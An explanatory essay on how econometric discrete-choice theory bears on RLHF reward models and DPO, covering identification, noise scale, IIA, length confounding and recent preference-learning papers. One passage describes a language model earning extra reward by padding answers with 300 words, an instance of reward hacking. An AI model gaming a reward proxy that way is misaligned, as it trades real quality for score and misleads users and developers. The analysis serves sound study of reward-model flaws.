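Here *r* is the immediate reward, *δ* is the discount factor, and *V* (in this subsection only) is the value of being in a state. With Gumbel noise on each month's options, the probability of an action is exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*)) divided by the sum of exp(*Q*(*s*, *a*)) over all actions. Up to a constant, *V*(*s*) is the logarithm of that sum. Rust's model is a conditional logit in every month, and this month's utility includes the value of next month's choice through the logsum.

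In 2008 the AI researcher Brian Ziebart and his colleagues wanted to infer what drivers care about from the routes they take, a task called inverse reinforcement learning. They reasoned from entropy instead of utility, looking for the most random distribution over routes that still matched the average features of the observed ones. In that distribution, the probability of a route is proportional to the exponential of its total reward.

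When actions have certain results and there is no discounting, the two models coincide. At each step Rust's probability is exp(*Q* − *V*), and *Q* equals the immediate reward plus the *V* of the next state. Multiply the probabilities along a route and every intermediate *V* cancels, which leaves

P(route) = exp(total reward − *V*(start))

Christiano and colleagues' formula uses the same exponential of summed rewards, but the choice is between two clips instead of all possible routes. DPO's best policy also has this form if a whole answer counts as a single action. It also weights each answer by its probability under the starting model, and *λ* log *Z*(*x*) corresponds to *V*(start).

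Economists had noticed the connection by about 2020. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* cites a 2020 review comparing inverse reinforcement learning with economists' structural estimation, and a 2021 review covering its descent from dynamic discrete choice. The survey's author, Pranjal Rawat, also announces a companion survey with Rust on inferring preferences from behaviour. "Descent" may be too strong a word, however. The algebra shows that the models agree under certain conditions, but Ziebart's argument from entropy could have led him to the formula without Rust's study of buses.

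### Whether anyone acted on the limits

Economists also kept using the convenient formula long after they learned of its main weakness. Gerard Debreu pointed out the weakness almost as soon as Luce published the formula. In a 1960 review of Luce's book, he objected that the odds between two options should change when someone adds a close substitute for one of them. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences dates the first remedy, the nested logit, to 1973. In 1978, Wise and Hausman still described the conditional logit as the most widely used method for choices among several options, while calling its central property "quite unrealistic in many choice situations". Their own model let the unseen parts of utility be correlated and let preferences differ between people. Hausman and McFadden published a formal test of IIA in 1984.

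Early RLHF researchers modified the formula where it caused problems. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, because a tired contractor will sometimes press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious. The probability of preferring the better clip therefore levels off at 95 per cent instead of approaching 100. They also noticed that comparisons don't determine the zero point of the rewards, so they normalized them. Contractors could also call two clips equally good or decline to compare them.

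AI researchers could also deal with new options in a way that McFadden could not, by generating new answers halfway through training and asking annotators to compare them. When Ziegler and colleagues did this for summaries of Reddit posts, annotators preferred the resulting model 71 per cent of the time to one trained only on comparisons of the original model's output. The extra rounds made little difference for simpler tasks, such as continuing a story in a cheerful style.

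Disagreement between people got much less attention. On two of their tasks, Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another about 60 per cent of the time on the best of four texts, where guessing would give 25 per cent. They agreed with the hired labellers only 38 per cent of the time on one task and 46 per cent on the other. They sent one query in twenty to five different labellers to measure agreement, and discussed the results as a quality-control problem. An economist could also use different people's answers to the same query to study whether those people want different things. The loss uses a single reward for everyone, so any lasting difference in taste becomes part of the noise.

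Citing Bradley and Terry leaves out McFadden's point that some of the noise comes from differences in taste. Someone who learned the formula from Thurstone or from chess would naturally take the noise to be error in a judgement or luck in a game. Christiano and colleagues likewise explain their 10 per cent allowance as human error. If all the noise were error, more comparisons would average it away, but differences in taste remain however much data the developer collects.

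Ziegler and colleagues recognized that predicting people's labels was not the same as finding out what they want, though they didn't cite welfare economics for this point. They called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same pool of people who had trained it, since success would show only that the model fitted those people's judgements. Their summarizers mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and labellers liked the results, perhaps because some of them used copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

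Four years later, *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO, 2023) simplified the training but kept the same model of the annotator. Its abstract reports that the method matched or improved the quality of summaries and single-turn dialogue, which is an engineering gain.

The charge of neglect is therefore wrong about the formula and mostly unfair about credit, but it has some merit about differences in people's preferences. Stanford's textbook warns that IIA fails when preferences differ across users, and says those differences should be respected rather than averaged away. But it also says future work must develop models that find hidden groups of people with similar preferences, when economists were already fitting logits to mixtures of subpopulations by 2000.

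## Checking what comparisons can and cannot pin down

Before asking whose preferences differ, an analyst has to ask what she could learn from any number of comparisons. Economists call this identification. If two models imply the same choice probabilities for every possible pair, they fit any set of comparisons equally well, and testing on held-out comparisons can't separate them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* calls identification the defining challenge for econometricians. Reinforcement learning researchers have traditionally worried more about computation, because they can generate whatever data they need from a simulator. A developer who has only a fixed set of annotators' choices is closer to the economist's position.

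### Only gaps within a prompt count

Adding the same amount to the rewards of all the answers to one prompt does not change the gaps between them, so it does not change the model's predictions. The amount can be different for each prompt. Suppose a reward model scores two answers about sleep at 2.0 and 0.5, and two answers about a tax form at 7.0 and 6.0. If we subtract 10 from both tax scores, the model still predicts that 73 per cent of annotators will prefer the first tax answer. So the comparisons give no reason to think that the tax answers are better than the sleep answers.

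The network still outputs a number for the tax answers. In the usual design, where the reward is a weighted sum *w*·*h*(*x*, *y*), any feature that depends only on the prompt cancels out of every comparison, as income does in a model of commuters. Training therefore gives no information about that feature's weight, which stays near its initial value. Part of the difference between a typical tax score and a typical sleep score comes from the arbitrary initial values of such weights.

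The unknown constant in each prompt's rewards doesn't affect RLHF itself, because the best policy for a prompt depends only on the differences in reward between answers to that prompt. The constants also cancel when a developer compares the average rewards of two language models on the same prompts. But they affect the result when a developer keeps every answer that scores above 3 for further training, ranks topics from best served to worst, or compares this month's average reward with last month's when users have asked different questions.

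DPO sets the constants by requiring a policy's probabilities to add up to one. In the engine example, this made both implicit rewards 0.76 lower than the original ones. The shift would be different for a different prompt, so implicit rewards are no more comparable across prompts than ordinary ones.

Comparisons between answers to different prompts, which Sun and colleagues tried in their simulations, would supply the missing information. If annotators also choose between an answer to the tax prompt and an answer to the sleep prompt, their choices determine the gap between the two constants.

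### Strong tastes or steady choices

Kenneth Train's *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation*, a standard textbook, pairs the rule about differences with a second one: the overall scale of utility is arbitrary. If *s* measures the spread of the noise, the probability of preferring A is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(*d*/*s*)

A utility gap of 1.5 with *s* = 1 gives an 82 per cent chance of choosing the better option, and so does a gap of 3.0 with *s* = 2. Since only the ratio of the gap to *s* affects choices, logit software sets *s* to 1, which gives the difference between the two noise terms a variance of π²/3, or about 3.3. This makes the noise scale the unit of measurement, so a reward gap of 1.5 means 1.5 times that scale, however large the noise really is.

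The unit causes trouble when it differs between two sets of data. Suppose crowd workers prefer the more accurate of two answers 82 per cent of the time and doctors prefer it 95 per cent of the time. A developer who fits the two groups separately gets reward gaps of about 1.5 and 3. The doctors may care twice as much about accuracy, or they may care equally but spot errors more reliably, which would halve their noise.

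With several features, the analyst can partly separate differences in noise from differences in taste. Suppose the crowd workers' weights are 1.0 on accuracy, 0.4 on brevity and 0.2 on politeness. If the doctors' weights are 2.0, 0.8 and 0.4, every weight has doubled, and a difference in noise is enough to explain the change. If the doctors' weights are instead 2.0, 0.4 and 0.1, the weights don't all change by the same factor, so the groups must differ in taste. In 1993 Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere turned this comparison into a formal test. The analyst fits a separate model to each group, then fits one model to both groups with shared weights and an extra parameter for their relative scale, and checks whether the shared model fits significantly worse.

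Ratios of weights are safe, because *s* cancels from them. Both sets of weights in the first case make accuracy worth 2.5 times as much as brevity. Economists for this reason prefer to report a ratio, such as the dollar value of an hour's travel, rather than raw coefficients. (Even when all weights double, the doctors might care twice as much about everything, a possibility that belongs with the problem of comparing utility between people.)

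RLHF uses the raw gaps between reward scores. With a penalty strength *λ* of 1, a gap of 1.5 multiplies the starting model's odds of giving the better answer by 4.5, and a gap of 3.0 multiplies them by 20. If doctors labelled the medical prompts and crowd workers labelled the rest, the trained model will move much further from its starting point on medical prompts, possibly only because the doctors made fewer mistakes. Tuning *λ* cannot correct this, because it rescales every gap by the same factor.

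### Connected comparisons and unanimous votes

Comparisons determine the difference between two answers' scores only if a chain of comparisons links those answers. If annotators compare A with B and C with D, but never compare across the pairs, a developer can add 5 to the scores of both C and D without changing the prediction for either pair. In a model with a separate score for each answer, the comparisons therefore have to link all the answers.

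A reward model built on features needs only that the compared pairs differ in each feature, and not always in the same combination. If both answers in every pair are equally polite, no amount of data can determine the weight on politeness. If the more polite answer is always 100 words longer for every extra point of politeness, the data determine only the combined effect of politeness and length.

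Between full connection and none there are degrees, and Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, propose a measure that applies to any kind of reward model:

connectivity = smallest value of [average of (Δ*f* − Δ*g*)²] / [variance of (*f* − *g*)]

Here *f* and *g* are any two reward functions the model could represent, and Δ*f* is the gap that *f* gives to a pair. The average in the numerator is over the pairs that annotators compared, and the variance in the denominator is over the answers to each prompt on which the developer will use the model. If the ratio is near zero, two reward functions can agree on almost every comparison in the data and still disagree on the answers to those prompts.

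When each answer has its own score, this measure reduces to a standard index of how well connected a network is. With three answers, A, B and C, and a fixed number of comparisons, spreading the comparisons over all three pairs gives twice the connectivity of comparing only A with B and B with C. When the reward is linear in features, the measure becomes the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix. That eigenvalue is zero in both of the politeness examples, which an econometrician would call collinearity.

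Pukdee and colleagues tested the measure on four reward models. Each was a linear layer trained on top of a frozen language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 10,000 pairs from a different public preference data set. They tested all four on pairs from one of those sets, UltraFeedback, with labels from another reward model. The margin in the results is the typical size of the fitted reward gap.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy, % |
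|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8 |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4 |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2 |

The first two data sets concentrate on safety, while UltraFeedback covers general instructions, so low connectivity here largely means that the training pairs rarely differed in the ways the test pairs did. SHP did better than either, despite its smaller margins. But four data sets are few, and even these don't all fit the pattern. PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of the connectivity of HH-RLHF and slightly higher accuracy. In the simulations, too, accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low but not always good when it was high. A developer could therefore use connectivity more confidently to reject a data set than to choose one.

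Large margins also helped in those simulations, most of all when comparisons were few. The scale rule makes this less surprising, because a margin in a Bradley–Terry model is a gap in units of noise. Annotators, real or simulated, were therefore more consistent in data with larger margins. Sun and colleagues advise comparing answers that are close in reward to estimate the size of a gap, whereas Pukdee and colleagues measure only whether the reward model puts two answers in the right order.

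Unanimous choices can rule out a finite estimate even when the comparisons connect all the answers. Suppose all ten annotators prefer A to B. The average loss is 0.049 if the fitted gap between their scores is 3 and 0.0025 if it is 6, and it keeps falling as the gap grows, so the maximum likelihood estimate is infinite. Statisticians call this separation. For a model with one score per answer, a finite estimate exists only if, however the answers are divided into two groups, each group has at least one answer that has beaten an answer in the other.

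A developer can keep the estimated gap from growing without limit by penalizing large gaps. If she adds 0.05 times the squared gap to the total loss from those ten votes, the estimate is 3.4. If she adds 0.005 times the squared gap, it is 5.2. The votes show that the gap is probably large, but its estimated size depends on the penalty she chooses.

This matters for reward models because most preference data contain one verdict per pair, so nearly every pair is unanimous. A network flexible enough to treat each pair separately could push all the score gaps towards infinity. Explicit penalties and early stopping limit the gaps, as does the fact that similar pairs share features and sometimes get opposite verdicts.

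Unanimous verdicts are a bigger problem for DPO. Its implicit reward gap is *λ* times a difference of log probability ratios, which becomes infinite only when the probability of the rejected answer falls to zero. For a pair with a unanimous verdict, the loss is lowest at that point for any positive *λ*. The penalty meant to keep the model near its starting point therefore does not change where the loss is lowest, and only the length of training and the limits of the network restrain the model.

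### Length and what nobody measured

The rules so far concern quantities that choices leave open. An omitted attribute does a different kind of damage, because the data then settle on a definite number that is wrong. Suppose that annotators' utility depends on length and completeness:

*V* = *a* × length + *b* × completeness

Suppose also that the analyst records only length, and that each extra 100 words comes with *c* more units of completeness on average. The fitted weight on length then includes the effect of the added completeness and is roughly *a* + *bc*.

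If *a* is zero, meaning that annotators do not care about length itself, and *b* is 1.0 and *c* is 0.5, the analyst's model gives length a weight of about 0.5 per 100 words. If annotators instead dislike length, with *a* at −0.2, the fitted weight is about 0.3, which has the wrong sign.

In a logit, unlike in ordinary linear regression, leaving out completeness also shrinks all the weights. The part of completeness that length does not predict becomes part of the noise, and the model measures everything in units of noise. If that part has a standard deviation of 1, the weights shrink by about 14 per cent, and the 0.5 becomes 0.43. An omitted attribute unrelated to the recorded ones would shrink the weights in the same way, but it would at least leave their ratios roughly right.

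A language model trained on this reward can gain 1.3 by adding 300 words of padding. The reward model then predicts that 78 per cent of people will prefer the padded answer, though people who do not care about length would split evenly.

A neural reward model can miss things that affect annotators' choices even though it processes the whole text, because some of what annotators respond to is hard to extract from text. An annotator may run the code in an answer or look up a date. If the reward model cannot check whether the code works, and working code tends to come with longer explanations, the model will score longer explanations higher because annotators preferred the working code.

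Economists face this problem whenever they estimate how much buyers mind a high price. Better cars cost more, partly for reasons that no data set records, so in a naive model buyers seem hardly to mind paying. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* traces a line of econometric methods that use instrumental variables to correct for this. An instrument for a car's price is something that shifts the price without directly affecting how much people like the car, such as the cost of steel.

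Developers have an easier option because they produce the answers themselves. They can write a longer version of an answer with the same content and ask annotators to compare the two. Both versions are equally complete, so the choices measure *a* alone. But if the longer version is also friendlier, the choices measure the effects of length and friendliness together.

A correction that takes less work is to include length as a separate term during training and delete the term afterwards. This works if the rest of the model captures completeness. If it doesn't, length was the model's only evidence about completeness, and deleting the term removes that evidence along with the bias. In the example with *a* at zero, the corrected model would stop rewarding padding but would also score a complete answer and a thin one the same. The developer needs the experiment with rewritten answers to find out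 whether the rest of the model captures completeness.

### When the curve is unknown

All of this assumes that the link function, which turns a reward gap into a probability, is logistic. It might have another shape, and Christiano and colleagues already changed it by assuming a 10 per cent chance that an answer is random.

A wrong curve distorts the gaps. Suppose half the annotators lean towards whichever answer appears first, the other half lean towards the second, and it takes a reward gap of 1.5 to overcome either habit. Apart from that they choose quite consistently, with a logistic curve four times as steep as usual. The share who prefer the better answer is then

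½ σ(4(*d* − 1.5)) + ½ σ(4(*d* + 1.5))

This curve is nearly flat in the middle. A gap of 1 produces a 56 per cent preference and a gap of 2 produces 94 per cent. Someone who assumes the usual logistic curve would infer gaps of 0.24 and 2.76 from those percentages, so the second gap would appear more than eleven times as large as the first, when it is only twice as large.

Econometricians found a way to estimate the weights without knowing the curve that relates utility gaps to choice probabilities. Stephen Cosslett's 1983 method requires only that the curve never slopes downwards. For each candidate set of weights, the analyst computes every pair's utility gap, sorts the pairs by gap and finds the curve of this kind that makes the recorded choices most probable. She then keeps the weights for which that probability is highest. The curve is simple to find by averaging neighbouring groups whose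 shares are out of order. For example, if the shares choosing the first option in four successive groups of pairs are 40, 55, 50 and 80 per cent, she replaces the second and third with their average, which is 52.5 per cent if the groups are equal in size.

Cosslett also derived a limit on how precise any estimate can be when the curve is unknown. Roger Klein and Richard Spady reached that limit in 1993 by replacing Cosslett's step-shaped estimate of the curve with a smooth one. Their method estimates the probability of choosing the first option in each pair using choices in other pairs with similar utility gaps. Neither method can recover the scale of utility, since doubling all the gaps and stretching the curve to match gives the same probabilities.

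Nathan Kallus, of Netflix and Cornell, carried these methods over to language models in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, which he first posted in December 2025 and revised in 2026. He starts from DPO's expression for the reward in terms of the best policy *π*\* and the starting model *π*₀. If the probability of preferring A is some unknown rising function Φ of the reward gap, then

P(A preferred to B) = Φ(*λ* × [log(*π*\*(A)/*π*₀(A)) − log(*π*\*(B)/*π*₀(B))])

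The prompt's constant cancels, as it does in DPO. Because Φ is unknown, it can absorb *λ*. This leaves a single-index model, in which the two answers affect the choice only through the difference in square brackets. DPO is the special case in which the developer assumes Φ is logistic. The result requires the language model to be able to represent the best policy *π*\*, an assumption Kallus calls realizability.

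Economists usually want the weights themselves, which they need strong conditions to identify, but Kallus needs only the policy. He replaces the fixed penalty with a budget for how far the model may move from its starting point, so the scale of the reward no longer affects the policy. In the engine example, the best policy has a KL divergence of 0.38 from the starting one. A developer who sets a budget of 0.38 keeps the engine 96.8 per cent of the time whether the rewards are 1.0 and −0.5 or 2.0 and −1.0, because doubling the rewards also doubles *λ*, from 0.5 to 1.0. The developer therefore needs to learn the reward only up to a constant for each prompt and one scale factor shared by all prompts.

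With an unknown curve, even that much takes some variety in the data. If each prompt has only two possible answers, a developer could cube every reward gap, adjust the curve to match and predict exactly the same choices. A third answer rules this out because gaps add up. If A is 1 above B and B is 1 above C, then A is 2 above C. Cubing turns these gaps into 1, 1 and 8, and no set of scores for three answers has those gaps. In general, a distortion *m* would have to satisfy

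*m*(*u* + *v*) = *m*(*u*) + *m*(*v*)

for all the gaps that occur, and the only rising functions that do so are straight lines through zero. The distortion can then stretch every gap by the same factor and do nothing else.

The data source must be able to produce all three pairs from a set of three answers, with gaps that cover the range densely enough, but annotators do not have to see all three answers at once. Many preference data sets contain only one pair for each prompt, so in practice a developer would rely on the network to treat similar prompts alike.

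Kallus proposes three ways of training the policy:

- Profiled SPO follows Cosslett. It alternates between fitting the best rising curve to the current policy's index and adjusting the policy with that curve held fixed. Kallus proves that it finds the right policy eventually but gives no rate, and its loss surface is rough.
- Orthogonalized SPO follows Klein and Spady, estimating the curve by smoothing over pairs with a similar index. An error in the curve affects the policy only through its square, so a moderately good curve is good enough.
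- Ranking SPO, based on a 1987 idea of Aaron Han's, avoids the curve altogether. It looks for a policy under which pairs where annotators chose the first answer have a higher index than pairs where they chose the second.

The estimated curve in the orthogonalized version can slope downwards, so an index that ranks all the answers backwards fits exactly as well as the correct one. Kallus fixes the sign after training by checking whether the index correlates positively with the annotators' choices. A developer who forgot this step might deploy a model that had learned to give the worst answers.

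The ranking version is simpler but has weaker guarantees. For one fairly complex class of reward functions, halving the bound on the error takes about 16 times as much data with the orthogonalized method and about 4,000 times as much with the ranking method. The exact ranking objective is also hard to optimize, so the experiments use a smoother substitute. This substitute resembles DPO applied to pairs of pairs, and the theorem does not directly cover it.

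Kallus ran a simulation with 10 possible answers and 1,000 comparisons, repeated 1,000 times, using the two-habit curve described above and varying the strength of the habits from 0 to 1.5. All the methods did well when the curve was logistic. DPO got worse as the habits grew stronger, and so did the ranking method, which also uses a logistic loss. The profiled method did less well overall, but its performance changed little as the habits grew stronger. The orthogonalized method did best throughout.

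The test on a real language model is small. Kallus used Qwen3-0.6B, which has 600 million parameters, and 5,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, each with two answers of at most 128 tokens. A separate reward model scored the answers, and he drew the preferences at random from a logistic mixture like the one in the simulation. He trained the model for 100 steps of four comparisons each and evaluated the results on 64 of the same prompts with the same reward model. He presents the experiment as a proof of concept for the robustness his theory predicts, not as a benchmark. It gives no evidence about whether real annotators depart from the logistic curve far enough for the method's added complexity to be worthwhile.

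Nor does an unknown curve deal with the doctors and crowd workers. The single-index model lets the curve take any rising shape, but it has to be the same curve for every prompt and every pair. If choices are steadier on some prompts than on others, the model is wrong again. (Charles Manski's maximum score method relaxes that assumption too, at the cost of recovering much less about the size of the gaps.)

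### Fitting Bradley–Terry when it is false

Most developers will go on using the logistic curve, so it helps to know what they get when it is wrong. Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley–Terry loss equals a constant plus a multiple of

average over compared pairs of KL(true preference probability, predicted probability)

The fitted model is therefore the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true preferences, with each pair weighted by how often annotators compared it. Economists have known the general principle since at least 1982, when Halbert White published an analysis in *Econometrica* of maximum likelihood under a wrong model. Pukdee and colleagues cite him.

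Because the fit weights each pair by how often annotators compare it, the choice of which pairs to show can change which answer gets the highest reward, even when nobody's preferences change. Suppose 65 per cent of people prefer A to B, 65 per cent prefer B to C and 65 per cent prefer C to A, which can happen even if each person's preferences are consistent. If annotators compare the three pairs equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives all three answers the same reward. If they compare A with B and B with C ten times as often as C with A, the best-fitting model gives A the highest reward and predicts that 72 per cent of people will prefer A to C, when the true figure is 35 per cent.

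More data of the same kind will not correct this. Pukdee and colleagues simulated preferences that obey the Bradley–Terry model and preferences that break it, choosing them so that both had the same best-fitting rewards. The fitted rewards converged on that target equally well in both cases, so convergence was no sign that the model was right. With 131,072 comparisons, the predicted preference probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the model was true and 6.6 points when it was false.

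Pukdee and colleagues also show that the model holds exactly when the odds of preferring A to B equal a number for A divided by a number for B. Odds therefore multiply along a chain. If people prefer A to B by 3 to 1 and B to C by 2 to 1, they must prefer A to C by 6 to 1. The condition holds if, for each prompt, one process produces the winning answers and another independently produces the losing ones. The reward is then the log of how many times likelier the first process is to produce an answer than the second. A developer can arrange this by building synthetic pairs from a "good" generator and a "bad" one.

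They also suggest that strong dependence between winners and losers, as when someone makes the preferred answer by editing the rejected one, is a sign that Bradley–Terry may be wrong. This is a poor test for ordinary annotated data. If annotators only ever compare one pair of answers and 82 per cent prefer A, the model fits perfectly, yet the winner completely determines the loser. Independence is sufficient for the model to hold, but not necessary. The rewritten answers that would separate length from completeness therefore don't invalidate the model, as long as annotators choose the winner and the edited answer isn't automatically labelled as preferred.

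The chain of odds is the better check, but a developer can apply it directly only if several annotators judge each of the three pairs. With one verdict per pair, she knows that someone preferred A to B but can't tell whether the odds were 3 to 1 or 30 to 1.

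## Testing whether similar options break the model

The logit also implies IIA, the rule that adding other options to a choice set never changes the odds between two already in it. This is hard to believe when a new option is almost a copy of an old one.

### Red buses, blue buses and near-identical answers

Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus. The bus company then adds blue buses with the same route, fare and timetable. Nobody cares about the colour, so half the commuters should still drive, and a quarter should take each colour of bus. The logit model instead predicts that a third will choose each option, because the even split between car and red bus implies that they have equal systematic utility, and the blue bus must have the same utility as the red one. The predicted share of drivers therefore falls from a half to a third, even though the new buses differ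 only in colour. This is the red bus/blue bus problem, a version of Debreu's objection to Luce's formula.

Suppose 60 per cent of annotators prefer the long answer to the short one in Lambert's example about sleep. The developer then adds a third answer, a copy of the long one with "caffeine" changed to "coffee".

| Answers on the screen | Short, % | Long, % | Near-copy of long, % |
|---|---|---|---|
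| Two | 40 | 60 | – |
| Three, as the logit predicts | 25 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| Three, as one would expect | 40 | 30 | 30 |

The error comes from assuming that each answer's *ε* is drawn independently. An annotator who likes the long answer because she wanted numbered steps will like the near-copy for the same reason, so the two values of *ε* should be almost equal. Independent draws instead give the long style two chances at a high *ε*.

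Austin Benson, Ravi Kumar and Andrew Tomkins found in 2016 that many real data sets violate IIA, as *Learning Correlated Reward Models* notes.

### What pairs can reveal

Developers mostly collect pairwise comparisons. The available check for these is the chain of odds, in which the log-odds of A over B and of B over C must add up to the log-odds of A over C. If A beats B 80 per cent of the time, the log-odds are 1.39. If B beats C equally often, the model implies that A beats C with log-odds of 2.77, or 94 per cent of the time. Suppose 100 annotators judge each pair and only 80 prefer A to C. The log-odds then fall short of the sum by 1.39, which is more than three standard errors.

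A share slightly below 94 per cent might only mean that the logistic curve is wrong. Normal noise would predict 95 per cent, and other curves would differ more. But any model that gives each answer independent noise from the same distribution predicts at least 80 per cent, so a share well below that rules out all such models.

Near-copies can pass this check. In the bus example every pair splits evenly, so the check holds because zero plus zero is zero. The sleep answers also pass, with two pairs at 60 to 40 and one at 50 to 50. A reward model can therefore fit every pair perfectly and still be badly wrong about choices among three answers.

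A slightly worse copy of an answer makes a better test, and developers can easily produce one. Suppose annotators split evenly between a short and a long answer, and 95 per cent prefer the long answer to a copy of it with a spelling mistake. Bradley–Terry then implies that 95 per cent would prefer the short answer to the misspelt copy. The true share is probably not far above 50 per cent, because few people who wanted the detail would give it up over one spelling mistake.

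### The Hausman–McFadden test

An analyst can test IIA when there are more than two options. Hausman and McFadden (1984), in *Specification Tests for the Multinomial Logit Model*, offered two sets of tests that were easy to compute.

The first test compares estimates from all the options with estimates from some of them. Suppose bus fares vary between commuters. Most will choose between a red bus and a blue one over a few cents, but hardly anyone will give up the car to save the same amount. A logit fitted to all three options has a single weight on price, which has to fall somewhere between these two responses. If the analyst keeps only the commuters who took a bus and refits the model to their choice of colour, the weight comes out much larger.

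Under IIA, the two estimates would differ only by chance. RDocumentation, a reference site for statistical software, explains the logic. If IIA holds, both estimates approach the truth as data accumulate, and the one from all the options is more precise. If it fails, only an estimate from a suitable subset does so. For a single weight, the test statistic is

(subset weight − full weight)² / (variance of subset weight − variance of full weight)

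In an invented example, the estimated weight is −0.35 per dollar from the subset, with a standard error of 0.05, and −0.20 from the full set, with a standard error of 0.02. The test statistic is 10.7. If IIA held, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5 per cent of the time, so the analyst rejects IIA.

A developer can't run this test on pairs, because removing one option leaves only one. She needs data like the best-of-four choices that Ziegler and colleagues collected, and a reward model whose features stay fixed while she refits the weights. It may be simpler to run an experiment with two randomly assigned groups. One group chooses between two answers, and the other chooses among the same two plus a near-copy of one of them. If the odds of choosing one original answer over the other differ between the groups by more than chance, IIA has failed.

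### Nested logit and probit

The nested logit, the first remedy, puts similar options into groups called nests. The commuter chooses between car and bus as if each were a single option, then chooses a bus. The value of a nest is

*κ* × log Σ exp(*V*/*κ*)

where the sum runs over the options in the nest and *κ* lies between 0 and 1. At 1 the model is the ordinary logit, and near 0 it treats identical options almost as one. If every *V* in the bus example is zero, the two buses together get 67 per cent of commuters when *κ* is 1, 59 per cent when it is 0.5 and 52 per cent when it is 0.1.

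IIA still holds among the options in a nest and among the nests, but no longer between the car and the red bus when a blue bus is added. The analyst normally has to choose the nests in advance. This is easy for buses, but she could reasonably group answers to a prompt by length, tone or conclusion. Benson and colleagues showed that the number of statistical tests needed to find the nests from data grows at least as fast as the square of the number of options.

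McFadden and Hausman's second set of tests fits a nested logit and checks whether *κ* differs from 1. Statistical Horizons, which runs courses in statistics, warns that three outcomes are too few to identify this parameter. When the options have no measured attributes, three shares that add up to 100 per cent contain only two free numbers, and estimating the two utility gaps uses both, leaving none to estimate *κ*.

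Instead of using nests, the probit gives the utilities a joint normal distribution in which any two can be correlated and some can vary more than others, as in Wise and Hausman's model. This requires many more parameters. With 100 options, a logit has 100 parameters, while a probit has 5,150 before the analyst removes the redundant ones. Recent methods have still extended probit estimation from about ten options to about a hundred. Mixed logit, another remedy, lets tastes vary across people.

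### Why three answers tell more than two

*Learning Correlated Reward Models*, posted in October 2025 by four researchers at MIT, proves that the pairwise comparisons in ordinary preference data cannot determine a probit's correlations, however many comparisons annotators supply. For any probit with three or more options, infinitely many other probits predict the same choice shares for every pair.

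The case in which all the means are zero makes this plain. Each option then beats each other option exactly half the time, whether their utilities are independent or nearly identical. When the means differ, a pair reveals only a ratio:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((*μ*(A) − *μ*(B)) / standard deviation of *U*(A) − *U*(B))

where *μ* is an option's mean utility. Three answers have two independent gaps in means and three such standard deviations. Since the scale is arbitrary, that leaves four unknowns, but there are only three pairs.

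Choices of the best of three supply what is missing. If all the means are zero, a standard formula for normal variables gives

P(A is the best of three) = 1/4 + arcsin(*c*)/2*π*

where *c* is the correlation between A's lead over B and A's lead over C. With independent utilities of equal variance, *c* is 1/2 and A wins a third of the time. If B and C are perfect copies of each other, *c* is 1 and A wins half the time, as the car does against the two buses. If the utilities of B and C have a correlation of 0.8, A wins 43 per cent of the time. Every pair splits evenly in all three cases.

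When annotators also judge the pairs, the analyst can work out how often they would rank the three answers in each order. For example, the share who rank C above A above B is the share who prefer A to B minus the share who pick A as the best of three. The shares for the six orders sum to one, so five of them are free, which is enough for the four unknowns. For more than three options, the proof joins triples that share two options, because the shared pair puts both triples on the same scale.

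The paper also gives an estimator. The number of three-way rankings it needs grows roughly as *n*²/*e*², where *n* is the number of options and *e* is the largest error the analyst will accept in any mean or covariance. Ten times as many options therefore require about 100 times as many rankings. No method can do much better, because every pair of options has to appear together in about 1/*e*² queries. But the guarantee also contains the factor 1/*γ*²⁴, where *γ* is the probability of the rarest order of any three options. Three options have six possible orders, so *γ* is at most 1/6 and the factor is at least 4.7 × 10¹⁸. The bound therefore shows how the requirement grows with *n* and *e*, but not how many rankings a developer should buy.

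In the experiments, a model saw how a person ranked four options and predicted which of two others that person would prefer. These are median accuracies:

| Data | Logit, % | Probit from pairs, % | Probit from best-of-three, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, equal means, correlated | 50 | 50 | 79 |
| Simulated, random means and correlations | 63 | 68 | 71 |
| Jokes | 61 | 59 | 61 |
| MovieLens, most-rated films | 59 | 55 | 59 |
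| Netflix, most-rated films | 61 | 56 | 61 |
| Sushi, ten kinds that everyone ranked | 66 | 65 | 68 |

On real data, the probit trained on pairs did worse than the plain logit, perhaps because it found correlations that didn't exist, as it had in a simulation without any. When trained on best-of-three choices, the probit no longer did worse, but it beat the logit only on the sushi data. The paper calls the improvement modest and points out that differences in average popularity dominate these data sets. None of them contains answers from a language model, so the size of the gain for reward models is unknown.

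The correlations mattered more when the models were used to choose a menu. Under the logit, the best two kinds of sushi to offer were two kinds of tuna, which mostly appeal to the same people. Under the best-of-three probit, they were one kind of tuna and sea urchin, which divides opinion and tends to appeal to people who care less for tuna. More of the test group found their favourite on the probit's menu. A developer whose chatbot shows two drafts faces a similar choice.

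### Four answers on the screen

Fitting a logit to choices from larger sets can give worse results than fitting it to pairs. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) shows this with the shares expected for the sleep answers, 40 per cent for the odd one out and 30 per cent for each of two equivalent answers. A logit fitted to those choices gives the odd one out the highest reward, by log(40/30) or 0.29, although 60 per cent of people prefer the other kind of answer. A logit fitted to pairs correctly puts the equivalent answers ahead by 0.41.

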